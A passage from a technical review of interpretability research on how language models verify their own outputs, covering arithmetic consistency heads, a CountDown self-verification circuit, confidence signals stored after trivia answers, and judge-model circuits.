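None of these steps adds 5 and 8. A solution that repeats the same wrong number should therefore pass, and it usually does. In the table, a pair counts as correct only if the model rejects the wrong solution and accepts the right one.

| Model | Only the equation is wrong | The same wrong number appears twice |
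|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The mathematics model's performance fell from almost perfect to very poor, but all four models completed every equation correctly when they had to supply the sum themselves.

To test whether the consistency heads cause the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where only the equation was wrong. The model then caught far more of the errors. But they multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1, making them stronger than any ordinary prompt would. Their six control heads came from layers 1, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 27, while the consistency heads were all in layers 12 and 13. The experiment shows that these heads can control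 the verdict, but it is weaker evidence about how much they contribute in a normal run.

### The right sum arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the circuit that computes the sum. They cut the prompt off at the equals sign and compared "5 + 8 =" with prompts such as "3 + 9 =". Most of the edges in this circuit were in the higher layers. Linear probes supported this finding. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 had made their comparison.

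If timing is the problem, making the sum available earlier should fix it. The researchers took the layer 22 state from the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the residual stream at layer 1 of the second digit. These positions make sense because the network predicts the next token at every position, even in text it is only reading. At the "1" of "16", its upper layers are predicting the next digit, which should be "3" but is written as "6". Adding the state puts the predicted "3" in the same place as the written "6", early enough for the middle layers to use.

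Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the equation did not fall much, so the added state had not simply erased the existing information. Similar interventions also greatly improved Phi-3-Mini and the mathematics model, but not Llama-3.2-3B. A useful further control would be to add the layer-22 state from a different sum, which should make the model reject correct solutions.

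An ordinary run can't move information this way, because layer 1 has finished before layer 22 begins. But Qwen2.5-1.5B has several layers after layer 22, and attention heads there could still retrieve the sum and compare it with the written result. So the fact that the sum appears late explains why the middle-layer check misses the error, but not why the model lacks a later check. Timing may matter, since Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which probes found the sum to a significant degree in the middle layers, and it also caught the most repeated errors. With four models, that could be a coincidence.

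In a different model family, the answer also becomes readable only in late layers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and examined its internal state at the equals sign. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy. The first digit of the sum became readable only much deeper, and accuracy levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five of the 26 layers.

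The model got half of Sun and colleagues' test questions wrong. One probe could still read the digit the model was about to write, and another could read the correct digit, both with over 90% accuracy. Comparing the two probes' outputs predicted the model's errors with similar accuracy. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct result than that the model holds a clean copy of it. Still, the late layers contain information that could expose an error before the model has written anything.

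### A check that works

In the puzzle game CountDown, the player must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on this game by reinforcement learning. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping its reasoning between the required tags.

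Training gave the model a rigid style. It writes one combination after another, works out each result, and ends each attempt with "(this works)" or "(not 28)". The model therefore judges each attempt in its own writing, and the first word in the brackets is the verdict. Because the style is uniform, researchers can automatically find where each verdict occurs.

Lee and colleagues approached the mechanism from both ends. Starting from the output, they trained a linear probe at the last token of each attempt to tell solved from unsolved. It was usually over 90% accurate at every layer after the first few. They then looked for parts of the MLP blocks that write along the probe's direction. The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

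MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Training fixes each vector v, while its weight m depends on the current residual stream x. In each layer, the researchers selected the 50 vectors closest to the "solved" direction and passed them through the unembedding to see which words each vector makes more likely. Many, especially in the second half of the network, promoted words such as "success", "correctly" and "yes". Vectors close to the "unsolved" direction promoted words such as "failed" and "not enough", mostly in Chinese.

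The researchers started from the input and searched for attention heads that could compare an attempt with the target. Of the 576 heads, 33 placed at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had reached it. All but one of these were in the first 22 of the 36 layers. The researchers then calculated, from the weights alone, how strongly each head's output would activate the success vectors.

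When the model writes "560 / 20 = 28", these heads attend to the 28 in the puzzle and write information that activates the success vectors, which make "this" more likely than "not". When Lee and colleagues switched off the three highest-scoring heads, all in layer 17, the activity of most success vectors fell to about zero or below. On 300 puzzles it had previously solved, the model rejected nearly every correct solution and kept searching. Switching off all 33 heads had a similar effect.

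Removing the success vectors themselves had less effect. "This" became less probable but was still the model's first choice. Part of the reason is that the activation function in Qwen's MLP blocks gives an inactive unit a small negative weight instead of zero. An inactive failure vector therefore enters the sum with its sign reversed, which often promotes words for success. Removing both groups was more effective than removing the success vectors alone.

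The researchers switched the three heads off only when the model had to give a verdict. This shows that the verdict depends on them, but the model may also need them to do the arithmetic or choose its next attempt. Showing a double dissociation would require switching them off throughout, and finding other heads whose removal spoils the attempts but not the verdicts. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different sets that also disabled the check when switched off. Head 14 in layer 17 is in all seven sets that Lee and colleagues list.

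### Before training, and in a larger model

The check existed before the reinforcement learning. Given five worked examples of the format, the base model Qwen2.5-3B also plays CountDown and marks its attempts right or wrong. Switching off the 33 heads made it reject almost all correct solutions, at least at first, but switching off only the three heads had less effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

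DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, is harder to disrupt. With the same 10% attention threshold, switching off the selected heads made it miss a correct solution altogether only 0.4% of the time. In another 25% of cases, it gave a wrong verdict and then corrected it. A 5% threshold selected 552 of its 1,920 heads. Switching off a subset of 351 of these disrupted nearly every first verdict, but the model still usually recovered, with remarks like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

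The 351 heads are almost a fifth of the total, which is too many to call a localized circuit. The larger model seems to have several ways to check an answer, one of which may simply be processing its own output again. The three-head result is probably largely due to narrow training on a single game.

Lee and colleagues also steered the model by adding the probe's "solved" direction to layers 24 to 36, and they printed three examples. In one puzzle with a target of 46, the model reached 52, wrote "52! Yes, we got it!" and submitted that answer. In another, with a target of 68, it declared that 66 was "exactly" right, then submitted an expression containing a number that was not in the puzzle. In the third, it accepted 52 for a target of 74 but soon wrote "No luck" and resumed searching.

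Steering changed the verdict, and through it the decision to stop, but the written calculations leading up to the false verdicts were the same as without steering. These examples are hand-picked, and the researchers describe steering as a side experiment.

### Why writing the number down helps

The two checks happen at similar depths, in layers 12 and 13 of 28 for the worked sums and layer 17 of 36 for the puzzle. They differ mainly in whether the text contains the number needed for the check. The CountDown model writes "28" at the end of its calculation, so every layer at every later position can use it, and the target is already in the prompt. Comparing the two numbers is also the right test, because solving the puzzle means reaching the target.

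To check "5 + 8 = 16", the model should compare 16 with 13. But if the solution repeats the 16, 13 appears nowhere in the text, and the network represents it only in its upper layers. The model therefore compares one 16 with the other. If this account is correct, making the model write out its own sum before judging the solution should make checking much easier.

The CountDown model has the same limitation, which appears in one of Lee and colleagues' transcripts. The numbers are 3, 87 and 38, and the target is 46. The model writes "87 - 38 - 3 = 116 - 3 = 113 (not 46)". But 87 − 38 − 3 is 46, so the model had found the solution and rejected it because it got the subtraction wrong. It compared 113 with 46 correctly, but that comparison did not catch the arithmetic error.

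### Checking against knowledge

Neither mechanism can check whether "form" is the name for a hare's nest, because the prompt contains no correct answer for an attention head to match. Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction between checks against the context and checks against prior knowledge. They speculate that similar directions are used for both, but their experiments cover only checks against the context.

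Models' behaviour suggests that they check arithmetic and facts differently. In the arithmetic tests, models could produce the answer but not judge it, whereas Davidson and colleagues found that models could verify newly taught facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, accuracy at producing the original facts collapsed, while accuracy at verifying them fell more slowly and settled at a higher level. This would not happen if the network had to produce the full answer before it could check a fact.

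In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues describe one way a check against knowledge could work. They trained very small networks on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. The attributes are either both correct or both random, so a network that can tell whether the first pair is true can better predict the last token. Telling true statements from false ones can help predict ordinary text for a similar reason. In a collection of news articles, pairs of false statements about events occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance.

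In the simplest version, one attention layer reads the subject x and the stated attribute y, and writes

ζ = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

Here g(x) is the correct attribute of x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct attribute is y. The vectors e represent subjects, the vectors u represent attributes, and all the coefficients are positive. The third term is the attribute that the network recalls, and the fourth subtracts the attribute stated in the text. If the statement is true, these attributes are the same, so the two terms largely cancel, as do the first two. If the statement is false, nothing cancels, and the squared length of ζ is greater by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ than for a true statement. A normalisation step then turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

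This design uses one store of facts for both generating and checking. The attribute the network recalls is both what it would write and what it checks a statement against. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer network, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a probe could not separate true from false statements until about batch 7,500. They present the mechanism as one possibility and do not expect it to apply unchanged to large models.

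Timing seems to be less of a problem for familiar facts. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, Ravfogel and colleagues could separate true from false statements about which language a person speaks. Accuracy was over 95% in all middle and late layers, and the separation was best at layer 11. Simple facts may be available early enough for a check in the middle of the network, while even a small sum can take longer.

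In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, checked the options in a question against what it knew. They asked it when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. A feature for "correct answer" was active on 1945. At the end of the prompt, where the model was about to name an option, attention heads located this feature and copied the matching letter. When the researchers weakened the feature on 1945 and added it to another option, the model's choice changed. In this example, the model's evaluation while reading determines what it writes. However, this is a single multiple-choice question, and picking an option is closer to judging than writing an answer from scratch is.

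The same model has an attention head that compares places using stored knowledge. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, though one is not. In 98% of them, the head at the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. The head's weights change this to −0.47, so cities that belong to the country receive little attention. Some of the heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found also attend to mismatches, but they compare digits rather than facts.

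Luger and colleagues warn against naming heads after such tests. The city head's behaviour was much harder to describe on ordinary text. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also fetched many other kinds of content that the context had marked as relevant, and none of the texts that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. The name "consistency head" is likewise based on eight templates for sums, and these heads may do something more general, such as finding earlier copies of the current token.

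Models may also differ in how much they rely on general-purpose judging components to check facts. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the circuit for verifying claims used these components far more in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen2.5-7B.

Larger models may be able to make the comparison that the small ones miss, between what the text contains and what the network itself predicted. *From Simulation to Enaction* tested this directly by asking a model whether it had written the opening of its own reply. After the model had answered a vague question, the researchers replaced its stored activity at the question's tokens with activity from a more specific question. The model then reported that someone else had written the opening, although it had written every word. Its answer evidently depends on comparing the reply with an intention stored at the question's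 tokens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) infers a similar comparison in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from their behaviour. Such a comparison detects unexpected text, which is not necessarily false, but for a model that always gets 5 + 8 right, "16" would be both unexpected and false.

### Depth and representation

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe computing and checking as structurally dissociated. That fairly describes where the edges lie, but their intervention suggests that the two tasks represent numbers similarly. If the upper layers had used an entirely different code for "3", adding a layer-22 state at layer 1 should have produced noise, but the early and middle layers could use it without translation. In three of the four models, then, the check seems to lack access to the sum at the right time, rather than the ability to read it.

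The technique comes from research on questions that chain two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models look up the second fact only after resolving the first, when the computation may already be past the layers that could supply it. Copying states from later layers back into earlier ones let the models answer some questions they had got wrong.

Another possible explanation for why such copying helps is that the late state strengthens a faint signal already present in the early layer. This would fit the findings of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who attribute many failures on multi-step questions to weak recall, or to weak extraction of what the model has recalled. Their paper, *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined questions that chain up to four facts. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-fact question first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate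 fact became readable at layer 5.6, at a different token. Results therefore need not become readable in the order of the logical steps, although two-fact questions showed no such inversion. Copying could also be strengthening a faint signal in the case of 5 + 8, since that sum surely appeared many times in these models' training data.

Whether an answer can be read from a layer also depends on the probe. Sun and colleagues found that a probe fitting digits to a straight line failed at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, while one that arranged them in a circle succeeded in the late layers. With only the first probe, they might have concluded that the model never represents the sum. Their other probes, including ordinary linear classifiers, all detected it in the late layers, which supports the timing that Bertolazzi and colleagues report.

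These results concern how the model represents numbers, and the CountDown probe is more informative about correctness. Its "solved" direction is present at the last token of an attempt, where the next token is an opening bracket whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The direction therefore can't just be a preference for the next token, so the model has some evaluation of its answer before it writes the verdict. But the model learned in training that a verdict always follows an attempt, and it may evaluate the answer only because it is preparing to write that verdict.

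## The evaluation stored just after an answer

Trivia allows a cleaner test than CountDown because giving a short answer such as "form" does not require a verdict. In two 2026 studies, a Google DeepMind group looked for an evaluation at the line break after such answers, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, and found one. The group argues that it comes from a computation partly independent of the one that produced the answer.

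### First-order and second-order accounts

The argument uses two accounts of confidence from neuroscience. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) puts both into one mathematical framework. Suppose a person has to say whether something on a screen is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). Their evidence is a noisy number, X_act = d + noise, and they choose "right" if it is above zero. Their confidence is the probability that this choice was correct, given a number X_conf. The two accounts differ in where X_conf comes from.

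In a first-order account, X_conf is simply X_act. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act|))

An X_act of 0.3 leads to the choice "right" with a confidence of 0.65. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because any evidence that favoured "left" would have changed the choice too. Such a person can be unsure but can never conclude that they probably made a mistake.

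In a second-order account, X_conf is a separate noisy sample that has correlation ρ with X_act. The person can choose "right" and then find that X_conf points left, which may push confidence below 0.5. They also use their own choice as evidence, because it gives information about X_act. If ρ is 1 and both samples are equally noisy, this account reduces to the first-order one.

Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case, in which new evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the old, so X_conf = X_act + X_new. If X_new is −0.8 in the example, the total becomes −0.5 and confidence in "right" drops from 0.65 to 0.27. Detecting an error therefore rules out the simplest first-order account but doesn't establish a second-order one. A better sign of second-order computation is that the act of choosing changes the confidence rating. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw cite,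 people's ratings separated correct decisions from wrong ones better when they decided before rating.

The framework does not specify how X_conf arises. It could come from a parallel pathway, from the same activity at a later moment, or from a noisy readout of X_act. Evidence for a second-order account therefore does not by itself show that generating and evaluating use separate machinery.

For language models, the DeepMind group uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens as the counterpart of X_act. First-order evidence alone can make stated confidence correlate with accuracy, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, so showing that correlation isn't enough. The group therefore asks whether stated confidence contains information that the token probabilities lack, and where in the network that information arises.

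Error detection is also weaker evidence in trivia than in a two-way choice. With two options, the chosen one always has at least half the probability, but the best guess among the many possible answers to an open question might have only 20%. A first-order model could correctly rate that guess as probably wrong even though it has no better answer.

### From the answer to the stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma rate its confidence in its earlier trivia answers, without any reasoning, on a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends in a colon, and the rating comes next. The model might work out the rating at this colon. Or it might evaluate the answer at the line break just after it, before the request for a rating appears, and retrieve the result later.

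The researchers first tried steering with a confidence direction, which they computed by taking the average residual stream over 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average over 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflects confidence and not correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

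Next they used activation patching. They replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which removed the information about what the answer was, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Then they restored the original state at one position and one layer. At layer 25, restoring the state at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

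To test whether the model's ratings normally depend on its internal state at the line break, the researchers replaced that state with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This changed some of the ratings, again mostly when done around layer 25.

To test whether the state at the line break only summarizes the answer, the researchers swapped it between trials with different questions. Putting a state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials of similar confidence changed the rating much less. The paired trials had questions and answers of similar length, but the questions could differ in difficulty, so the state may partly represent how obscure the question is.

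Finally, they traced the route by blocking attention between chosen positions in bands of 12 layers. For this they used a shorter prompt to ask for a digit from 0 to 9.

- When the line break could not attend to the answer, about 20% of ratings changed, with the peak at layers 22 to 28.
- When the final colon could not attend to the line break, about 21% changed, with the peak at layers 30 to 36.
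- When the final colon could not attend to the question or the answer, about 10% changed, no more than in a control.

The evaluation thus seems to travel from the answer's tokens to the line break, and from there to the final colon.

The results were less clear for the longer prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon. Blocking the direct path between those two had no effect, probably because the tokens in between pass the information along. Blocking all attention to the answer's tokens changed 70% of the ratings. Letting only the line break attend to them reduced this to 40%, so much of the information reaches the rating by other paths. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they have ruled out an evaluation made on request. They have good evidence of this for the final colon, but some of the evaluation could still take place at the tokens of the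 request itself. They describe the stored evaluation as the dominant pathway, not the only one.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma with numerical ratings, maths problems and multiple-choice questions. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step before answering, was a partial exception. Restoring or swapping the line break's state affected the model's ratings, but averaging the state out did not. Probes found information about confidence throughout its written reasoning, especially near the end, so the model may have had another source for its ratings.

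### The null effect just before the answer

The researchers repeated three of these interventions at the colon just before the answer, where the final state determines the answer's first token.

| Intervention | Colon before the answer | Line break after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the confidence direction | No effect | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 |
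| Restoring the state after corrupting the answer | No effect | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery in late layers |
| Averaging the state out | No effect | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |

If stated confidence were read from the signal that chose the answer, changing that signal should change the rating. A probe at the colon before the answer explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, so that position holds some relevant information, but the ratings did not appear to depend on that information.

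Token probabilities also predicted the confidence ratings poorly. Six summaries of them, such as the average over the answer and the value for its least likely token, together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. The state at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results as supporting a second-order account.

The null effect shows that the rating makes little use of anything stored at that colon alone, but it can't show that answering and evaluating rely on different features. Later positions can attend only to what the colon held before the last layer's output, so they never had access to the finished token probabilities. The network could still form the same preference again at the line break, because the question is still in the text and every position passes through the same MLP blocks with the same stored facts. An intervention at the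 colon would leave the question and those blocks intact.

The answer was also already in the prompt, so steering at the colon could not change which answer came next. If the model had been writing the answer, steering might have changed it, and the evaluation might well have changed as a result.

Changing one position may also have no effect because the same information exists elsewhere. In the DeepMind group's second study, averaging out the line break alone did not impair the model's ability to detect errors at any layer. The researchers do not conclude that the line break is irrelevant, because its contribution appeared once they also averaged out the answer's last token. Likewise, the null effect at the colon may not mean that the colon is irrelevant.

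The comparison with token probabilities is weak because, as Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SCIURus*, these probabilities mix uncertainty about an answer's content with uncertainty about its wording. A better measure of the generating signal would be how often the model gives the same answer when asked many times. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that models trained to predict their own accuracy relied on two signals, one of which tracked this consistency and did not simply come from the output scores. So some of the 38% that token probabilities do not explain could still be first-order information about how strongly the network favours its answer.

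In multiple-choice questions, the position just before the answer does matter. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma four possible answers and a fifth option for declining to answer. Steering at the last token of the prompt moved the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is consistent with the trivia result, because the model can evaluate the candidates before it picks one when they are all in the text. Steering also acted on the choice itself, since declining was one of the options and the researchers built the steering direction by comparing trials in which the best answer scored far above that option with trials in which it scored close to it.

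The same study offers better evidence for two signals. When the model could not decline, a probe applied just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in the confidence it later stated. Another probe explained 58% of the variation in confidence calculated from its output probabilities. The two confidence measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict which questions a model would decline in all four models tested, including GPT-4o and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Kumaran and colleagues say that this fits a second-order account but does not uniquely establish one. Two noisy measures of a single quantity could also correlate weakly and each improve the prediction.

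### Detecting and correcting errors

If the model stores an evaluation after each answer, it might use that evaluation to catch mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma first answered each question and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it then saw the question and its answer and judged whether the answer was correct, replying only "Y" or "N". Finally, it saw its verdict and gave the answer it now believed was right.

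Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its verdict strongly influenced whether it changed a wrong answer on the second attempt. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, and about a third of the changed answers were then right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The researchers argue that this gain requires a separate evaluation. Gemma had always picked the most probable token the first time, so a luckier draw can't explain the improvement. But the first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers were often long and contained some reasoning, which may account for part of the gain. A useful control would be to ask the question again with the same freedom to reason, but without showing Gemma the first answer or the verdict.

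To find out what the line break contains, the researchers trained probes on its state at layer 30. They compared the probes with a behavioural baseline that combined simple measures, such as token probabilities and stated confidence. For predicting the verdict, the baseline also included whether the answer was correct. The scores in the table are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance level.

| What is to be predicted | Cases | Baseline | Probe |
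|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict on its answer | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Its verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it will change a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer will become right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Patching then tested whether the line break's state affects the verdict. The measure was d′, which compares how often the model endorses correct and wrong answers:

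d′ = z(share of correct answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and a d′ of 0 means that the model doesn't distinguish the two. In a sample of 1,000 questions, corrupting the answer's tokens reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 recovered all of it. Probes could also predict the verdict from positions after the line break, but restoring two of those positions had no effect.

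Averaging out the line break alone, by contrast, made no difference. Averaging out the answer's last token at layer 27 left a d′ of 0.82, and averaging out both positions left 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation. The same was true in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Predicting a verdict and predicting the truth

The score of 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often wrong. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would mark as correct the same 68% of wrong answers that Gemma endorsed. The comparison with the baseline also favors the probe, because the baseline uses only a few numbers, while the probe reads a state from the same run that produces the verdict. The more interesting finding is that the probe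 can predict the verdict so well before the request for it appears.

Gemma's stated confidence predicted whether an answer was true with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the average token probability. If the evaluation used knowledge that was unavailable during answering, one might expect stated confidence to do better than token probability. The evaluation could still be useful if it misjudged different answers than the token probability did.

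The probe is only modestly good at predicting which errors the model will fix. Given one error that the model will fix and one that it won't, the probe ranks them correctly about 61% of the time, a score of about 0.61. The baseline scored 0.475, which is no better than guessing. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.679 and the baseline 0.575. The probe scored 0.862 when the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but in that task the model has only two labels left to choose from after it drops its first.

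The probe may only detect how well the model knows the subject. Researchers call this P(IK), for "I know", and define it as the model's probability of answering a question correctly, whatever answer it gives on a particular occasion. Kumaran and colleagues estimated it by randomly sampling 20 answers to each question and counting the correct ones. Adding the probe to a baseline that included P(IK) still raised the AUC for whether the second answer was right from 0.915 to 0.934. The high baseline suggests that this test covered all the questions, most of which Gemma got right the first time and answered the same way again. The result does not show whether P(IK) explains the 0.614 for the 856 changed answers.

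The researchers also found a cosine of 0.007 between the probe directions for the verdict and for P(IK), and concluded that the two are independent. But another of their results suggests that a low cosine is weak evidence of independence. A verdict probe trained on the sentence-pair task had a cosine of 0.13 with the trivia probe, yet it predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUC of 0.934. (The trivia probe predicted the sentence-pair verdicts with an AUC of only 0.587.) A better test would be to measure how well the P(IK) probe predicts the verdicts.

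One experiment bears directly on whether answering and judging share knowledge. GPT-4o wrote other wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and Gemma judged these alongside its own, with every answer labelled as "the candidate's". Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers. Of GPT-4o's wrong answers, it endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. The high rate for Gemma's own errors could reflect shared knowledge, but it could also reflect a difference in the questions. Gemma's own errors all come from questions it failed, while GPT-4o's wrong answers also cover the many questions Gemma could answer. A fair comparison would use only the questions Gemma got wrong.

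Kumaran and colleagues compare answering to recall and evaluation to recognition. A person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. On this view, the network performs two different computations on the same stored facts, rather than drawing on separate knowledge. This is the middle of the three arrangements set out at the start. The experiments fit it well, but they would also fit a single preference that the network computes again after the answer, with some added noise.

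### Comparing the circuits for answering and for confidence

Neither DeepMind study compares the components that produce an answer with those that produce the evaluation. Teplica and colleagues made such a comparison, but for confidence before the answer. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters on five sets of mostly factual questions. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the share that were correct. They trained a probe to predict this share from the last layer's state at the end of the question. The probe's output, p, estimates P(IK).

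They first applied activation patching to 100 questions such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?" They set the input vectors of the subject's tokens to zero, then restored the network's state at one place at a time. They recorded p and also m, the probability of the correct answer's first token. If the same parts of the network matter for both, each restoration should recover the same fraction of each:

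[m(restored) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)] = [p(restored) − p(corrupted)] / [p(clean) − p(corrupted)]

In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m.

They also removed whole attention or MLP layers, one at a time. When removing a layer hurt accuracy, it tended to change the probe's output as well. The fit was typically looser, with a median of 33% of the variation explained, but it was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. A third test, which removed random sets of layers, supported the same conclusion. Teplica and colleagues conclude that the components for answering and for confidence were "largely, albeit not entirely, the same". One difference was that the attention heads that carried the two kinds of information to the end of the question were often in different layers.

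The design makes some of this overlap inevitable. The probe reads the same final state from which the model picks its first answer token, so damaging that state affects both measures. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that removing an early or late MLP layer can also damage the model more generally. The probe is an addition to the network, and the network itself may not use P(IK).

These findings are compatible with the DeepMind results because the two kinds of confidence differ. P(IK), like the value estimates that some models form before answering, depends only on the question, so it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question. The evaluation at the line break also depends on the answer, and it may need components that P(IK) does not. To test whether the components that write the evaluation also help produce answers, researchers would have to identify them, switch them off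 while the model answers new questions, and see whether its accuracy falls.

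## How a judging model turns its evaluation into a verdict

After a model evaluates something, it still has to turn the result into an answer, and the kind of answer the prompt asks for can change the verdict. Feldhus and colleagues showed Gemma-3-12B two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether the sentences were similar.

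Researchers have proposed that a judging model evaluates an item in the same way whether it has to answer with a number or a label, and that separate components then translate the result into the required format. If so, some apparent errors of judgement are really errors in this translation. To test this, the researchers traced a circuit for each format and looked at what the two circuits shared. They also removed the shared part to see whether the model lost knowledge along with its ability to judge.

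### One item, two formats

The five models in the study were Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama-3.1 8B. They judged whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a conclusion follows from a premise, how similar two sentences are, how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful a chatbot's reply is. Only the last task involves judging an answer to a question.

Each task has two prompts. For grammar, one asks how acceptable a sentence is on a scale of 1 to 5 and ends with "Rating:". The other asks whether the same sentence is acceptable and ends with "Answer:". The researchers paired good items with bad ones of the same length in tokens, such as a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and used between 100 and 500 pairs per task. As the measure of the model's rating, they took the expected value over the five possible digits:

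EV = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

A version of attribution patching then estimated how much each connection contributes to the difference in EV between the good and the bad item. It also scores connections between token positions, which matter when a model has to compare two sentences. For an attention head that moves information from position i to position j, the score is

score = A(j,i) · (Vᵢ(good) − Vᵢ(bad)) · ∇Zⱼ

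Here V is the information available to the head at position i, A is the attention weight from position j to position i, and ∇Z is how sensitive the rating is to the head's output at j.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly the whole difference in EV. The failures include the helpfulness task in Gemma-3-12B, where 200 connections recovered almost nothing.

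### The latent evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues call the part that the two circuits have in common the latent evaluator, and the remaining parts task formatters:

latent evaluator = rating circuit ∩ label circuit

rating formatter = rating circuit − label circuit

The rating circuits for different tasks also overlap. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for grammar and for inference from a premise had a component IoU of 61%, and those for grammar and helpfulness had 49%. The edges overlapped less, with IoUs of 16% to 42% across pairs of tasks. For comparison, two circuits traced from separate halves of a single task's data had an edge IoU of 22% to 77%, depending on the task. The circuits for different tasks therefore share a good deal, though some of what they share may be the steps for reading a question about a scale and producing a digit.

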